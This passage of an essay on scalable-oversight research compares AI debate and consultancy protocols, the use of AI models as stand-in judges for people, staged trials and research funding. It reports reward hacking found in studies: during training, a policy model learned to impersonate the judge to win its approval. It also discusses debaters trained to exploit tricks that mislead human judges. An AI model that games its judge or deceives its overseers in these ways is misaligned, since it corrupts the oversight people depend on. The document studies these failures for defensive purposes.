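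Outside review is often optional for studies run by companies. The main US rules on human research, known as the Common Rule, cover research that federal agencies conduct or fund. They usually don't apply to a company that pays for its own experiment, although medical products and some states have separate requirements. Such a company can hire a commercial review board, rely on a university partner's board, use an internal panel or have no review. In 2014, researchers published an experiment in which Facebook had changed the emotional content of 689,003 users' news feeds. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, decided that its board did not need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment. The journal later published an expression of concern about consent. AI companies are in a similar position when they use their own users to test how persuasive or agreeable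 a model is.

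## Using AI models in place of human judges

A language model can read a debate and give a verdict in seconds for a few cents. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* analyzes 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models. At the $4.50 base rate Liu and colleagues paid participants, 75,000 human verdicts would have cost about $340,000. Researchers can also change one sentence of a debate and ask the same model again, while a person would remember the first version.

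Some of this research is about model judges themselves. Developers train models against these judges and have to study them to learn how they fail. But a researcher who uses a model to learn how people would judge needs evidence that it responds to arguments as people do. The amount of evidence needed depends on whether the model replaces participants entirely, screens the materials before people see them, or reduces the number of people a study needs.

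Replacing human judges is the most demanding use of an AI model. A model used to estimate how accurate people are has to be about as accurate as they are. Comparing two protocols is easier, because switching from one to the other only has to improve the model's accuracy about as much as it improves people's. But a model used to find the questions that mislead nearly everyone has to get the same questions wrong as people do.

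### What studies without participants have found

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) replaced human judges with models weaker than the debaters. Earlier work had mostly used tasks where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. This study added tasks in mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to argue for a randomly assigned answer. But when the judge could see all the evidence, debate did not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone.

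*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* studied when debate helps such a judge. One model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a second copy of the model, the critic, agreed or disagreed. The judge saw the whole problem. The researchers compared this with open consultancy, which has no critic. They scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by accepting every answer.

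Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no clear difference for the other two. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic claimed. Debate helped mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In training, accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, because it rewards the model for bad work.

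Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a success and a failure in *When does debate help a weak judge?*. In the success, the problem was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given sum. The sum must be at least 2n − 1, because the top node's subtree contains all n nodes and the other n − 1 subtrees each contain at least one node. The proposed program rejected only sums below n. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample cases and accepted the program. When a critic stated the true minimum and gave a counterexample, the judge worked through a case with three nodes and a sum of 3, saw that the minimum was 5, and rejected the program.

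In the failure, the critic correctly warned that a program gave the wrong output when n was 0. The judge, a small OpenAI model, dismissed the warning by citing a special case for n = 0 that wasn't in the code. Among the correct verdicts that researchers reviewed, this judge had done its own checking in 82% after consultancy but only 31% after debate. People may also check less when a critic seems to be doing it for them. Only a human study can show whether they do, but the model results are a good reason to record how judges check claims as well as what they decide.

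Judges who saw only the critic's opening did as well as those who saw the full exchange. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a similar result for reading questions: a model judge was nearly as accurate after reading two consultants who couldn't see each other's arguments as after reading a debate. In the same study, training the debaters to win made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate, while training consultants to win did not help. If people also get most of the benefit from the first exchange, researchers could shorten the debates and afford more participants.

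### Watching a judge fail during training

Model judges are most useful in studies of training, which needs far more verdicts than people could give. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the model judge gave eight verdicts on each solution, and the researchers averaged them to set the reward. The math problems had known answers, which the researchers used to track accuracy but not for training.

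Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% when the answer key set the reward. The critic made a bigger difference later in training, when it kept accuracy near its peak. Accuracy fell without it as the model learned to fool the judge. This stability matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because a developer who has no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

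The researchers could also see how the judge failed. By the time training without a critic was 30% complete, about 90% of solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training. When the researchers added a critic with no word limit, it soon won almost every debate by writing more, so they penalized critiques that exceeded a limit of at most 150 words.

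These findings required no human participants, and a human study would have been too expensive to produce them. They apply directly to developers who use model judges. The researchers acknowledge that the findings are weaker evidence about people, because the judge and the model in training had similar designs and training data. A person supervising a much more capable AI may fail in different ways.

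### The same debates, judged by people and models

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* allows a more direct comparison, because people and models judged debates about the same scientific discoveries. In some runs, the researchers told a model to hold a general belief about the subject, and this belief was right in half of the cases and wrong in the rest. The table shows accuracy before and after debate, and asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

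| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |

Three small open models all became less accurate without an assigned belief, and one of them, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

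The paper's title is too broad for these results. Most of the larger models already knew most of the answers, probably from their training data, so they had little room to improve. GPT-5.2 gained only 5.6 points, but that cut its errors by 37%, compared with 28% for the main group of people. When assigned beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about ten points, roughly the same as the overall gain for people who read debates.

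The disagreement between models is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to use them in place of human participants. A researcher who tested only Claude Sonnet 4 would have predicted that debate makes people less accurate, and one who tested only GPT-5.2 would have predicted that it makes them more accurate. Researchers would have had no good way to choose between these predictions without human data.

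Assigning a false belief to a model also differs from finding a person who holds one. Debate corrected people's mistaken beliefs much more often than it overturned correct ones. With a wrong belief assigned, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1% and GPT-5.2 from 16.7% to 5.6%. The instructions asked models to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so the results may partly show how each model handled conflicting instructions.

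Adding more copies of a model does not make up for this. Majority votes made groups of people more accurate after debate, but votes among three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not significantly improve accuracy. Copies tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand verdicts from one model are more like one participant answering a thousand times than a thousand participants. Discussion helped panels of seven judges drawn from different models, whose accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers had also given those judges different personas, so the mix of models may not explain the improvement.

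### Models that play a particular person

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tried to make GPT-4o imitate human judges more closely by giving it the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of people in the paper's human study. GPT-4o then judged claims from that study. With these personas, it was right 78.5% of the time after debate when the debaters knew the persona, and 77.3% when they didn't. People were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time.

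The researchers see this as a sign that persona judges could supervise AI systems well. But a stand-in that outscores people by eight points is a poor match for studying how people judge. After debate, GPT-4o agreed with the human judge in 66.1% of cases with a persona and 67.9% without one, so the personas did not make its verdicts more like people's. After consultancy, personas raised agreement from 52.2%, which is close to chance, to 64.7%.

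Debate did beat consultancy for every type of model judge, as it did for people, so the models got the main comparison right. In Khan and colleagues' study of hidden texts, debate also helped both people and models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* suggests that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. If so, models should be better substitutes for people in hidden-text experiments, where neither knows the story, than on questions that the models have already learned to answer and the people have not.

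### Can models predict experiments on people?

Social scientists have studied whether AI models can predict the results of experiments in general. Luke Hewitt and colleagues circulated a large test in 2024, and *Nature* published it in 2026 as *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*. A model that predicts well which treatments work best may still be wrong about how well they work. Suppose three protocols actually improve accuracy by 2, 4 and 6 points, and a model predicts 6, 12 and 18. The predictions correlate perfectly with the real effects but are three times too large, so a researcher who used them to choose a sample size would recruit one ninth of the people needed.

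Other tests have been less encouraging. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which models did not behave like the people they stood in for, and recent work in which post-training made models worse at predicting human choices. It argues that training on human preferences is one of the causes, because the answers people want from an assistant are not the answers they would give.

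In the earlier example of hedged and flat answers, if people hedge half the time and a model imitates them perfectly, preference training can lead it to answer flatly 88% of the time. Raters like the model more, but it no longer represents how people answer. Any consistent preference among the answers has this effect on a model that starts as a perfect imitation. A model that starts out unlike people could become more like them, but it would match them exactly only if raters' preferences happened to correct each difference by the right amount. The researchers found no consistent evidence of this in three preference datasets.

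They then trained two small models, from the Qwen and Llama families, on answers that people had written and voted on in online forums. Giving popular answers more weight made the models worse at predicting new human answers than weighting all answers equally. Favoring unpopular answers or shuffling the weights at random had the same effect, so uneven weighting was enough to cause the loss regardless of which answers it favored.

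Yuan and colleagues conclude that using a preference-trained model as a proxy for people "may be a category error". That is plausible for written answers, but the study did not test verdicts on debates, and a model could write unlike a person and still be misled by the same arguments. The most useful result for oversight research may be that training a model directly on human answers worked better than instructing it to play an ordinary forum user, which changed its average style but recovered less of the variety among people. By analogy, researchers who need a stand-in for human judges should probably train one on human verdicts, as Buhl and colleagues' safety case assumes developers will do, instead of describing a person in the prompt.

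### Cheap experiments make it easy to find the wanted result

Model judges are cheap and fast enough that a researcher can try many prompts and models, stop when the result looks right, and report only that version. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) describes 2,430 versions of an experiment testing whether models' estimates shift toward a number mentioned beforehand. The versions varied the model, instructions, questions and treatment of outliers. The effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a researcher could have found three models that agreed on almost any conclusion.

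Oversight results depend on such choices too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that a simpler prompt for the judge cut one pair's gain from 14.0 points to 7.3. Vaccaro recommends preregistering the exact model version, the full prompts and the rules for discarding answers, and disclosing how many prompts the researchers tried beforehand. The version matters because a company can change a model without changing its name.

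### Screening materials before people see them

Researchers can use a model to sort through hundreds of candidate questions or arguments and pay people to judge only the most promising. For the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o checked claims against six criteria, such as whether a false version would be plausible, and the researchers then chose 121 by hand. This saves money, and the model's mistakes matter less than they would if it gave the final verdicts, though the screening can still bias the result.

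Suppose that of a researcher's 100 misleading arguments, 20 would sway people, 20 would sway a model, and 10 would sway both. If the human study includes only the 20 that sway the model, half of them will sway people. The researcher might conclude that such arguments work half the time, when the true figure is one in five. The study will also miss the 10 arguments that sway people but not the model, which an automated safety check would miss too. Liu and colleagues' study of rhetorical devices carries both risks because its screening step kept only devices that had swayed a model.

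One remedy is to include some rejected items in the human study. The researcher could test all 20 selected arguments plus a random 16 of the 80 that the model rejected, so that each of the 16 represents five rejected arguments. If 10 of the selected arguments and two of the 16 rejected ones sway people, the estimate for the full set is (10 + 2 × 5)/100, or 20%, which is correct. The human study covers 36 arguments instead of 100. The estimate from 16 rejected arguments will be rough, but it is unbiased.

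Researchers do not need to correct for screening if they only want to show that a weakness exists, because a single argument that reliably fools people is enough to show this, however they found it.

### Using model verdicts to need fewer people

A model that is too unreliable to replace people can still make a human study more precise through prediction-powered inference. The model judges many debates, and people judge a random sample of them. The researchers then use the human judgments to correct the model's average.

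Suppose a model judges 20,000 debates and is right in 80% of them. People judge a random 500 of these and are right in 65%, while the model is right in 82% of the same 500. People scored 17 points lower than the model, so the corrected estimate of human accuracy is 80 − 17, or 63%. The model did better on the 500 debates than on the full set, so they were probably slightly easier than average, which would make 65% a little too high. This method works even if the model is less accurate than people, because the correction removes any constant difference between them.

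If the model's scores have little to do with people's, this adjustment adds more noise than it removes. Researchers can limit the damage by giving the adjustment a weight, λ:

estimate = people's average + λ × (model's average on all debates − model's average on the sample)

The estimate is the 63% above when λ is 1, and 65% when λ is 0, which leaves out the model's verdicts. A verdict scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and r is the correlation between a person's score and the model's score on the same debate. The best λ is r times the standard deviation of people's scores, divided by the standard deviation of the model's scores. With this λ and a very large number of model verdicts, the variance of the estimate is (1 − r²) times the variance with people alone.

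| Correlation r | People needed for the precision of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 910 |
| 0.5 | 750 |
| 0.7 | 510 |
| 0.9 | 190 |

The choice of the weight λ matters most when the correlation is modest. If human and model scores vary equally, using λ = 1 at a correlation of 0.5 does not reduce the number of people needed. That number also depends on how many extra model verdicts there are. At a correlation of 0.9, a study with only one extra model verdict for each human verdict would still need about 595 people.

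High correlations are unlikely for right-or-wrong verdicts, because individual people are hard to predict. Suppose people are right 65% of the time, and the share who are right varies between debates with a standard deviation of 15 points. Even if a model predicted the exact share for every debate, its predictions would have a correlation of only 0.31 with individual people's scores, which would reduce the number of people needed from 1,000 to about 900. A correlation of 0.9 is possible only if nearly everyone is right about some debates and nearly everyone is wrong about the rest.

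The COVID-19 study's figures imply an even smaller reduction in the number of people needed. After debate, GPT-4o and people agreed 67.9% of the time, compared with about 58% if their errors had been unrelated. This implies a correlation of about 0.24, if the published accuracy and agreement figures cover the same sessions. At that correlation, a study that needed 1,000 people would still need about 940. For the more accurate persona judges, the same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.13, and the study would need fewer than 20 fewer people.

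The method should help more when most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. If a model can predict which questions people find hard, its verdicts on hundreds of extra questions can show whether the ones people answered were typical, which recruiting more people can't do. But researchers still need an answer key for every extra question.

### Arguments that target people

The correction to a model's score is valid only for arguments like those in the sample used to calculate it. Suppose people judge 70% of ordinary debates correctly and a model judges 80% correctly, so researchers subtract 10 points from the model's score to estimate human accuracy. A developer then trains an AI to win over human judges. People's accuracy drops to 50%, but the model's drops only to 78%. The researchers therefore estimate human accuracy at 68% and report a 2-point decline, when the real decline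 is 20 points.

Training tends to cause this kind of failure. An AI rewarded for human approval will use whatever misleads people, including tricks that don't work on the model. If such a trick appears in one ordinary argument in 1,000, a sample of 500 human verdicts would miss it about 61% of the time, and finding one or two cases would barely change the correction. Training could then make the trick common. An AI trained against the model judge would instead learn tricks that fool the model but not people, such as announcing that the judge is convinced. The correction would then be wrong in the opposite direction.

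The model judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also became steadily less reliable during training without a critic. A researcher who measured its reliability only at the start would have trusted it for too long.

Researchers therefore have to collect new human verdicts throughout training, on a random sample of the AI's current debates. With 300 people at each of ten points in training, the study would need 3,000 people, and each estimate of human accuracy would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. The judge model can still judge every debate in between, and a sudden change in its scores would be a reason to bring in people sooner.

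## Pilots, replications and the organisations that run them

A study that follows one model through training with 3,000 human judges would be a big commitment, and it may be too early to make it, because debate protocols keep changing and each new model makes the last study's transcripts look dated. Meanwhile, AI companies are choosing how to supervise their models with little evidence about how human judges perform.

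### Start now or wait?

In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, Geoffrey Irving said he thinks the leading companies plan to handle alignment by shaping a model's character, having models help supervise models, and monitoring the results closely. He said there are many ways to do the supervising, and companies might pick one that fails without knowing it. An alignment mistake may not show until the model has done serious damage, whereas a mistake in improving a model's abilities produces a weak model, which somebody eventually notices and fixes. If he is right, companies can't rely on discovering bad oversight through use, so they need evidence that their oversight works before they use it.

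Irving thinks superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will most likely arrive within two or three years but could take ten. If a team started in October 2026 and spent two months trying to break a protocol, three on a pilot, six on a large trial and six on a replication, it would finish in March 2028, a few months before the earliest date in Irving's range.

Voudouris and colleagues also urge speed, saying in their workshop proposal that cognitive scientists are uniquely placed to answer these questions, "but only if we engage seriously and soon". In 2019, OpenAI's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gave a different reason for starting early. It argued that some flaws in an alignment method might appear only when complex questions of value are discussed in ordinary language, and that models of the time might be too weak to hold such discussions.

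The argument for waiting is that a large trial measures one protocol precisely, and the measurement loses most of its value if researchers then replace the protocol. Debate may well need replacing, since Irving says there is still no good solution to obfuscated arguments. He also says, without giving figures, that models' accuracy decays after a couple of turns of back-and-forth argument, whereas people can debate for hours. If that is true, recent experiments with short model debates tested a much simpler game than a more capable AI would play. A good result might persuade a developer to trust the protocol in conditions that the trial never covered. Irving himself doesn't conclude that human experiments should wait.

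These arguments count against a large trial of today's protocols, but much less against small experiments, which researchers can cheaply repeat when the rules or the models change. AISI asks for work on experimental design and for small trials "to improve future work in the area". Its example is OpenAI's human studies, which exposed ways for dishonest debaters to win. AISI doesn't say that small trials must always come first, or what result would justify a larger one. It adds that researchers studying auditors may have to build some test settings from scratch, which is another reason to start preparing before a protocol is ready.

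### What should stop a study

Drug developers have a similar problem, because a large trial of a bad drug wastes money and can hurt people. They usually begin with a few dozen volunteers and run a large randomized trial only if the early results are good. Oversight researchers could work in similar stages.

| Oversight study | Rough equivalent for a drug | Result that should stop the work |
|---|---|---|
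| A few skilled people try to break the protocol | First doses, to look for dangerous effects | A dishonest strategy keeps winning whatever the researchers change |
| Pilot | Small trial in patients, to choose a dose and look for signs of benefit | Judges need no help, the AI can't mislead them, or the main trial would need more judges or questions than anyone can afford |
| Preregistered trial | Large randomized trial | The benefit is too small to matter, or judges catch fewer wrong answers |
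| Replication by another team | Second large trial | The benefit disappears with new judges and questions |

OpenAI's debate experiments were a good example of the first stage, because the team kept fixing flaws until it reached obfuscated arguments, which it couldn't fix.

A protocol that nobody breaks may still have a flaw. If ten attackers each have a 20% chance of finding a particular flaw, all ten will miss it 11% of the time, rising to 60% if each has only a 5% chance.

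The main purpose of a pilot is to estimate the numbers needed to plan the trial, such as how accurate judges are without help and how much results vary between judges and between questions. A pilot is usually too small to show whether the protocol works. With 40 judges per group, a protocol that raises accuracy from 60% to 70% will show no benefit about one time in five, and a protocol with no effect will appear to add at least ten points about as often.

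The pilot also needs a fair number of questions. If researchers estimate from four stories that a protocol's effect varies between stories with a standard deviation of 10 points, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 6 to 37, even if they measured each story's effect perfectly. With 40 stories, the range would be about 8 to 13.

In the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, far fewer people without a model succeeded than the researchers had planned for. A pilot with 30 people working without a model would probably have revealed this. At the actual success rate, two or fewer of them would have succeeded about two-thirds of the time, compared with 6% of the time at the planned rate. The pilot would have been expensive, but much cheaper than a trial that was too small.

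Before the main trial, researchers should decide on the smallest benefit worth having. If they choose five percentage points, and a trial with 1,500 judges per group finds a benefit of one point, with a 95% interval from −2.5 to 4.5, the protocol has failed. A much wider interval, like the one for final accuracy in the study of scientific discoveries, would justify neither adopting nor dropping the protocol.

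Shi and colleagues' raters did slightly better overall when a model did part of the task, but they became a weaker check on the model. A preregistered plan could count such a result as a failure despite the higher average. It should also specify when the researchers will look at the data. If they test for significance halfway through and again at the end without adjusting for it, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 8%.

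Replications need to be larger than many people expect. If the first trial only just reached significance and its estimate was exactly right, a second trial of the same size would have only a 50% chance of reaching significance. Raising that chance to 80% would take about twice as many judges. A nonsignificant replication is therefore a poor reason to abandon a protocol, unless its confidence interval also rules out a benefit large enough to matter.

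Passing all four stages is weaker evidence for a protocol than for a drug, because a drug is the same chemical in every trial, while a model in training adapts to whatever is judging it. Irving gives the example of a Go program trained to beat one weak opponent, which learns moves that work only against that opponent and then loses badly to a strong player. An AI trained to persuade human judges could likewise learn tricks that earlier attackers never tried, so researchers should repeat at least the first stage after any major change to the debaters.

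### How much replication there has been

The human oversight experiments from 2025 and 2026 include the COVID-19 study, the experiments in *Confirmation bias*, the study by Shi and colleagues, the study of scientific discoveries, and Liu and colleagues' detective stories. None of these five repeated another's experiment with new judges and questions. Two of them appeared only in October 2026, so other teams have had little time to repeat them.

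Some similar studies do agree. Debate raised accuracy in both the COVID-19 study and the study of scientific discoveries, and consultancy did not. Earlier, Michael et al. and Khan et al. both found that judges answering questions about stories they could not read were ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. But both teams took their questions from QuALITY, so a quirk of those questions could have affected both results. Samuel Bowman also co-wrote both papers, so the teams were not fully independent.

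When researchers reanalyzed two older results, from Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment and Wen and colleagues' 2024 study, both came out weaker. Two cases prove little, especially since people tend to recheck results they already doubt. But summary figures alone would not have been enough for either reanalysis, because one required the participants' conversations and the other required details of how the researchers had trained the model.

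Oversight researchers should release their transcripts, every verdict and the code, after removing anything that identifies participants. If they publish all the questions, future models may learn the answers in training, so they could publish half and give the rest privately to a team that wants to replicate the study.

Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered their persuasion experiments, and Hong and colleagues preregistered the main outcome of the biology trial. Oversight researchers have as much reason to preregister. In the study of scientific discoveries, for example, debate's advantage over consultancy is distinguishable from zero by one reasonable measure but not by another. Preregistration would commit researchers to one measure in advance.

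Stopping rules also depend on people being willing to report that they stopped. Irving wants his new organization, Resolution, to celebrate negative results as much as positive ones, and notes that some of the most famous results in complexity theory are obstacles. Oversight researchers have a fairly good record of reporting negative results. Parrish and colleagues put theirs in the titles of both their papers, and the New York University team wrote up a code study it had abandoned after two pilots.

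### Who was supposed to run these experiments?

OpenAI's 2019 hiring call in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* named experimental psychology, cognitive science, economics, political science and social psychology, along with neuroscience and law. OpenAI researchers had also helped organize a workshop at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, and they continued to meet its leaders regularly. Irving says he hired Barnes, whose experiments became the best-known result of this effort.

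Readers have since disagreed about which social scientists the call was for. Some took the title to mean that AI safety had room for social scientists of every kind. Others thought it described a few jobs for people who already ran quantitative experiments, could program and could work closely with machine learning researchers.

The call fits the broad reading better, although it included a request for experience in designing rigorous experiments. The narrow reading is probably closer to what the work requires now. When people played the debaters, a psychologist could run the whole study without using a model. Today someone on the team has to generate thousands of model arguments, record the exact settings and analyze verdicts that vary by judge and by question. An economist or legal scholar could still help design the incentives or write the questions, but would need colleagues to do the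 rest.

Seven years after OpenAI's call, Voudouris and colleagues described their workshop as "a call to arms" and wrote that cognitive science had played only a limited role in how companies develop frontier AI. Two of the five organizers work at AISI. The workshop appears in the proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society's 2026 meeting, where they write that "AI alignment remains poorly understood". The proposed program lasted four hours and had six talks, three of which the organizers labeled as addressing how weaker agents can supervise stronger ones. Small groups had half an hour to discuss the research agenda, including which experiments would most advance the field, which is enough time to find collaborators but too little to agree on a shared trial.

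### Where the money has gone

The AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers, in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. AISI shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60. The UK government says the funded projects are in eight countries.

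Cognitive science is one of the funded fields, but the announcement doesn't break down the money by field. It describes three projects in detail, none of which is an experiment on human judges. One is building an AI that is safe by design, another applies the economics of incentives and information to AI control, and the third aims to make training more predictable.

Paying participants doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million. At the rates worked out earlier, a study with 3,000 crowd workers and 100 expert-written questions would cost about $61,000, or a little under £50,000 at the exchange rate Business Today used. That excludes salaries and the cost of running models, but a medium-sized grant could cover those for a small team.

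The AI Security Institute (AISI) also counts the much larger persuasion study, with 77,000 participants, as its own work, so its staff know how to recruit people on that scale.

The next round of grants may be a better opportunity for human studies. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* gave summer 2026 as the expected date for new applications. The first round took about seven months from launch to awards, so a team that relies on a grant should allow for a similar wait before recruiting.

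Irving, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, has left AISI and co-founded Resolution, which has raised $160 million from the funder Coefficient Giving and has nearly 30 staff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. The funding is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. Resolution will work on scalable oversight, but Irving told 80,000 Hours that it will focus mainly on mathematical theory and on automating research with AI. He is looking for machine learning engineers, mathematicians, computer scientists and physicists. He also invited people to propose areas he had missed, so Resolution could still fund human experiments, but they are not among its initial priorities.

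### What outsiders and companies each lack

When OpenAI joined the Alignment Project, it said that frontier developers are uniquely placed to do research that depends on advanced models and a lot of computing power, Business Today reports. Outside researchers can pay to use a released model and tell it to argue a side. They usually can't test a model before its release, and they can train a debater only from an open model or within the limits a company sets for its customers. They also have to work around safety training, which made Claude refuse to argue dishonestly in the New York University pilots. A company could train a version without that restriction and keep it internal.

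Companies have different problems. Their staff may lack the right expertise, since a background in machine learning is not enough to carry out these experiments, according to the 2019 hiring call. A company also has a commercial interest in finding that its oversight works, and it can choose not to publish a study that finds otherwise. OpenAI's vice-president of research, Mia Glaese, acknowledged part of this problem in Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*, saying the field needs independent teams to test different assumptions. OpenAI says its contribution to the Alignment Project doesn't influence which projects receive grants.

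A company and an outside team could share the work of a trial. The outside team would write the questions and keep the answer key. The company would run its trained debaters on those questions and hand over every transcript. The outside team would then recruit the judges, follow a preregistered plan and publish the result whatever it was. With 100 questions and five transcripts per question under each of two protocols, the company would need to produce only 1,000 transcripts.

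This would not be enough for the first stage, in which attackers need to try an argument, see how it fails and try another. For that, the company would have to let a few outsiders work with the debaters directly. In studies of auditors, records of an AI's real work may contain information that the auditors aren't allowed to see. AISI suggests developing tools that redact or paraphrase such material. Researchers would then have to check that these tools don't also remove evidence of sabotage, for example by planting some evidence and seeing whether it survives.
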